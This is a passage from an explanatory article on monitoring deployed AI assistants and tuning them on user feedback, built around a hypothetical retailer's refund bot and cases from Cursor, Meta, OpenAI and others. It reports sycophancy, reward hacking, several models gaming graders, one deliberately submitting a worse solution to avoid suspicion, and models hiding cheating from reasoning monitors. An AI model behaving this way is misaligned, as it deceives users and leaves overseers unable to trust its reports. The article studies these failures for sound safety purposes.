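Any of these methods can miss a correct answer that has become wrong. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places in the United States differ by state, county or precinct and change with every election. If a voter asks the same question as in the last election and the model gives the same answer, every chart stays flat even if that answer is now wrong.

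The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions like these before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Its report of 26 October covers 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races. NPR published the October results on voting logistics in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In those results, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline.

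Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

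The 13.9% includes answers that were never right as well as answers that became wrong, so it does not measure drift alone. It is not publicly known whether the companies' own monitoring had already found these errors. But outsiders published the errors only eight days before the election, and by then some voters had presumably acted on them.

The companies could have prepared for some of this drift, because election officials publish deadlines in advance. The retailer can do the same by giving each fact in its documents an expiry date. If the courier's prices are valid until 31 December, the software can stop quoting them on 1 January unless someone has confirmed them.

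### Hours, weeks or a complaint

The retailer can see large changes in its customers' requests within hours. It receives about 4,200 requests an hour, so a rise in gift questions from 2% to 15% raises the hourly count from 84 to about 630. A jump in refusals, escalations or unreadable output is just as easy to see, and an hourly probability test would usually detect a different model within a day. The text-only test can also run hourly, but its developers counted a change only after it had lasted four days.

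A gradual loss of correctness takes much longer to detect, because someone has to score the answers. With 400 scored answers a day, a rise in wrong refunds from 0.5% to 0.75% takes about two weeks to detect with reasonable confidence. By then the assistant will have granted about 3,500 extra wrong refunds.

Users and outsiders still tend to be the first to notice faults that affect few requests, problems with qualities that no scorer measures, and outdated facts. In both of Anthropic's published incidents, complaints came before the company's own tests showed a problem. The retailer can at least get complaints sooner by putting a "this answer is wrong" button under each reply. It can then keep a running total of the reports for each version of the refund page and have an employee read the first few the same day.

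## Does tuning on feedback remove failures or create new ones?

A customer who reports a wrong answer helps the retailer find one failure. The retailer can also use the report to change the model so that it makes the same mistake less often.

Suppose customers send 6,000 questions a day about late refunds, and the assistant wrongly grants a refund in one of every five answers. An output check that catches 90% of these 1,200 wrong answers lets 120 through, and the assistant writes about 1,200 more the next day. If tuning cuts the error rate from 20% to 2%, the assistant writes only 120 wrong answers a day, and no customer has to wait for a check.

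Cursor, which makes a code editor, chose tuning over filtering for a similar reason. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a filter that GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used in 2022. It scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and the programmer's response to the previous suggestion, and hid any that scored below 15%. A filter like this can work, but the model still produces the suggestions that the filter hides, and Cursor's team wanted a model that didn't produce them.

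### Kinds of feedback

| Signal | Example at the retailer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The customer clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Customers like a refund they should not have received |
| Edit | An employee rewrites the assistant's draft before sending it | The employee may have changed only the tone |
| Retry | The customer asks the same question again | The first answer may have been a correct but unwelcome refusal |
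| Expert label | Staff who know the refund rule mark the answer | Staff can label only a few answers and sometimes disagree |
| Judge score | A judge model compares the answer with the order date | The judge makes mistakes of its own |

Customer ratings are a poor guide to whether the assistant applied the refund rule correctly. Suppose 5% of customers who wrongly receive a refund click thumbs-up, and 10% of those who are correctly refused click thumbs-down. The retailer would collect 60 positive ratings of wrong answers and 480 negative ratings of correct ones. Tuning on either kind of rating would push the assistant towards granting more late refunds.

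In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suggests that models probably learn to flatter when the person who wrote the request also judges the answer. The retailer can reduce this risk by having its staff judge the answers instead.

Engineers also need a rule for turning behaviour into a label. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a code suggestion counts as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or does nothing for 10 seconds. This rule can label a good suggestion as rejected just because the programmer stopped to answer the phone.

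### From one wrong refund to a new version

Suppose the assistant tells the customer with the 41-day-old headphones, "Yes, we will refund you." The customer clicks thumbs-up, but an employee who reviews the trace marks the answer wrong.

Engineers first remove personal details, duplicates and test accounts from the data, and compare the employee's label with the order record. They also check whether the model caused the error. If the software had fetched an old refund page with a 60-day limit, training the model to refuse would teach it to ignore its documents. Keeta's pipeline avoids this by training only on errors that engineers trace to the model.

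If the model did cause the error, the easiest fix is to change the prompt, for example by adding "count the 30 days from the purchase date in the order record". Engineers can test this change within hours and undo it with little effort. If the error persists, they can retrain the model, which changes its parameters (weights).

To do that, they can build preference pairs. Each pair contains one request and two answers, with a label for the better one. Here the better answer is "I'm sorry, you bought these 41 days ago and our limit is 30 days", and the worse one is the promised refund. The engineers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A common formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

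P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the refusal scores 1.2 and the promised refund scores −0.3, the formula gives the refusal an 82% chance of being the preferred answer. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels.

The pairs must also include cases where a refund is correct. If every preferred answer is a refusal, the assistant may learn to refuse a refund to a customer who bought the headphones 12 days ago.

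Customers rarely supply pairs of answers to compare, because each customer sees only one. A reward model can instead learn to predict a single answer's rating. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested this on a public collection of pairs by discarding one answer from each. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the answer that people preferred.

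In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers test the new version on cases they kept out of training, then release it to a small share of users (a canary release) and measure the failure rate again. If the share of wrong refunds has fallen but correct refunds have also become rarer, the training pairs were probably unbalanced.

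### Cursor's code suggestions

Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it produces a lot of feedback. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain their reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer has a chance p of accepting, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

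A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15. A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

To update the model, the training software changes the weights in proportion to:

reward × ∇ log π(a | s)

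Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability. A positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Because the method needs actions from the current version of the model, Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh data before the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

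The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new one would show 79, and programmers would still accept about 30, so the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49.

This is the best evidence here that tuning can do what a filter does. But Cursor did not publish the actual acceptance rates or explain how it compared the two models, and a programmer can accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

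Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The software collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant loss of quality.

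In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, and without the number of users or any confidence intervals, nobody outside Cursor can judge how much of either gain is due to chance.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta published a fuller account, including the drawbacks. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer, and they do so for about 0.1% of answers. The researchers trained a reward model on 1 million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one.

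They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least 1 million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
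| Change in live heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent. The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger and would probably hold up under a stricter test.

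The 16% fall in the helpfulness score is hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. The preference formula suggests that, with a difference of 0.25, people would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. This loss is modest but affects ordinary answers, while the gain is an extra 28 hearts in every 100,000.

The "bye" figures arose because people often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said "bye". Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

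The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. The gains were largest in role play, relationship advice and casual chat. A shop that tuned its assistant this way might make it friendlier but less likely to refuse requests it should refuse.

The same reward model was much better at forecasting. The average score it gave a version's responses to 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live use, across ten earlier versions. Meta had not trained any of those versions directly for hearts. An operator can therefore use ratings to predict whether customers will like a new version without training that version on the ratings.

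Few operators could copy Meta's method. If the retailer's customers reacted as rarely as Meta's users did, it would collect 100 heart reactions a day and need almost three years to reach 100,000. Each round of training also took Meta one to two days on 256 high-end chips. A few thousand answers corrected by staff are a more realistic source of feedback for the retailer, and a better one for the refund rule.

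### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta found its unwanted behaviour in an experiment, but OpenAI released a sycophantic update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. Sycophancy means pleasing people at the expense of honesty or their interests. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

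OpenAI had trained the update with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this version, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used fresher training data and made changes related to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

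The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline tests of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. In a live comparison, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. However, some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and its researchers had discussed the risk, but no test before release measured it.

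OpenAI released the update, choosing the favourable numbers over the testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could hardly have detected the flattery from the live comparison, which relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used as a reward in training. If people rate flattery highly, training on ratings produces more of it, and a test based on ratings then scores it as an improvement. Lambert adds that researchers tend to trust what they can measure over a tester's impression, and rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose.

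### Why OpenAI could not name a single cause

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. But if predicted ratings make up 20% of the total score and the main signal makes up the rest, the honest answer scores 0.54 and the flattering one 0.56, so training favours flattery.

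OpenAI said the ratings probably contributed, but its early assessment was that each of the changes may have played a part. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

To separate the causes, OpenAI would have had to train a version with every combination of the changes and measure sycophancy in each. The three changes it named would require eight versions, and it had made other changes too. Its account, published on 2 May, describes no such experiment. Each change had passed its own test, but that doesn't rule any of them out as a cause, because the tests did not measure sycophancy and the problem may have needed several changes at once.

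Lambert thinks a reward model trained on ratings was probably too easy to exploit. That explanation fits Meta's results, but Lambert relied on OpenAI's public account and had no access to the training data.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when live comparisons look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' judgement and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These measures should make sycophancy easier to catch, but a sycophancy test will not reveal a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

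### Learning what the grader rewards

Flattery exploits people's preferences. A model can also exploit the software that calculates its reward, as Cursor found twice with Composer.

When training Composer, Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model wrote an invalid tool call. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A valid attempt scores −0.4 on average, but an invalid call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

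Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no reward for code it did not write. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall, and changed the reward. With Tab, the zero reward for showing nothing had produced the restraint Cursor wanted. If the retailer gave no penalty for passing a customer to an employee, its assistant might similarly learn to hand over every difficult question, including those it could answer.

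Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes such tricks more likely but also easier to notice, because users complain when their work does not get done. Users are less likely to complain about flattery or a refund they should not have received than about a broken tool call.

A more general danger is that the model learns to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that obeys the developer behaves the same as one that tries to please the grader, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed.

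Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training to teach these preferences because a model might have recognised a test if the prompt had stated them.

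Each copy then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per case.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

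The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the documents set the grader's preferences against those of users or OpenAI's leadership, the later versions followed the grader's preferences more often. When the conflict was between two other parties, the results changed comparatively little.

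To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, each to please a different party. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy had learned to please.

These versions of o3 are old, had no safety training and faced a deliberately forced choice, so the 87% does not show how often a released model lies. The training also rewarded success on tasks, not customers' ratings. The result matters most to an operator that trains its model against an automatic judge. The retailer's assistant could learn to satisfy the judge rather than follow the refund rule, and the two behaviors would look the same until the judge made a mistake.

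Newer models can also adapt to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers. The model then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

Some models cheat far more often than others. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that tests by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026 found cheating rates of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Modern training therefore does not always produce a high rate, though these tests do not show which differences in training explain the gap.

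### Penalising what the model admits

Developers can try to discourage shortcuts by penalising any mention of them in the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which such a penalty reached the reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the answers associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

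Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end, the same 26% rise. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions would have missed 11 cases at the start and 46 at the end. Admitted cases would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone who counted only those would have concluded that cheating was declining.

In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, although one small run is not enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

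### Can safeguards keep tuning honest?

Defenders of tuning accept that a single reward is risky and recommend combining several. Meta's results partly support this. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes, and the helpfulness score fell by about 4% instead of 16%. But the share of answers containing "bye" still nearly tripled. OpenAI's update also combined several rewards, and adding a reward can weaken the existing ones.

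Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a stricter arrangement in which hearts count only if an answer is already helpful. The retailer could treat its refund rule the same way by giving the lowest possible reward to every answer that wrongly promises a refund, however much the customer liked it.

Training on a wider range of tasks may not help either. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward.

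The defenders also recommend keeping some scorers out of training, so that the model is never rewarded for satisfying them. Google's comparison run supports this, since the model's written reasoning stayed informative when it was not penalised. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that rewarding a model for passing a monitor of its reasoning could make it more capable and better behaved if the training pressure was light. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on that paper, explains that models learned to hide their intentions under stronger pressure, and therefore advises never training on the tool that detects misbehaviour.

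Even a separate scorer loses some independence if engineers use it to test 50 versions and always release the highest-scoring one, because this selects for the scorer's mistakes. A model may also guess what a new scorer will reward. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model decided to follow users' wishes because it expected graders to reward that.

Human review has been better at noticing problems than preventing them. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to its metrics. Meta's researchers found the repeated goodbyes by reading answers. But people can read only what a model writes. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's internal activations showed signs that it was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning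 mentioned one.

Finally, engineers can limit how far each update moves the model. They commonly subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − β · Σ new(i) · ln(new(i) / old(i))

Here old(i) and new(i) are the probabilities of output i before and after the update, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if nothing has changed.

The penalty measures the size of a change, not whether it is an improvement. If the old assistant wrongly granted 20% of late refunds, reducing that rate to 2% gives a KL divergence of about 0.15, and so does raising it to 45%. A strong penalty would therefore slow down improvements as well as harmful changes.

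The evidence for the KL penalty as a safeguard is mixed. Meta used one and still got the goodbyes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models trained with the penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. These models misbehaved less outside the training tasks than models trained without the penalty, so the penalty may reduce wider misbehaviour while making monitoring harder.

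### Can tuning replace an output check?

Tab is the clearest case of tuning replacing a filter, but the programmer still sees every suggestion and decides whether to accept it. This check takes almost no effort, and ignoring a bad suggestion does little harm. The retailer's customers cannot provide the same check on the refund rule, because they may not know the rule and they gain from the mistake.

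Suppose tuning lowers the error rate on the 6,000 daily questions about late refunds from 20% to 2%. Suppose also that the output check catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones.

| | Wrong refunds promised to customers each day | Correct answers held back each day |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,200 | 0 |
| Output check only | 120 | 96 |
| Tuning only | 120 | 0 |
| Both | 12 | 118 |

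Tuning alone does as well as the check here and holds back no correct answers. Using both removes another 108 wrong promises a day, but only about 48% of the check's flags are then correct, down from about 92% before tuning. At $89 for each wrong refund, the check would still save about $9,600 a day, so the retailer would probably keep it. If each mistake cost only a few cents, the retailer might reasonably rely on tuning and a regular sample.

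The last row holds only if the check catches the tuned model's errors as easily as the old ones, which it may not do if it also supplied the reward. Suppose the check flags 1,080 of the 1,200 wrong answers and misses the other 120, which use vague wording such as "you should see the money soon". Training against the check cuts the errors it can recognise to 54, but the assistant learns the vague wording and uses it in 300 wrong answers. The retailer's chart shows a 95% improvement, but the total number of wrong answers has fallen by only about 70%, to 354, of which the check catches 15%.

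To avoid this, the retailer can tune on one set of staff labels and measure the result with another. It can also keep the lock on the payment tool, which works regardless of how the assistant words its answer.

A tuned model also adapts slowly when a rule changes. If the shop extends its refund limit to 60 days for Christmas presents, it can edit the refund page and the payment rule the same afternoon. A model that has learned from thousands of examples to refuse after 30 days may keep refusing. An output check that uses the new limit would catch those refusals from the first day.
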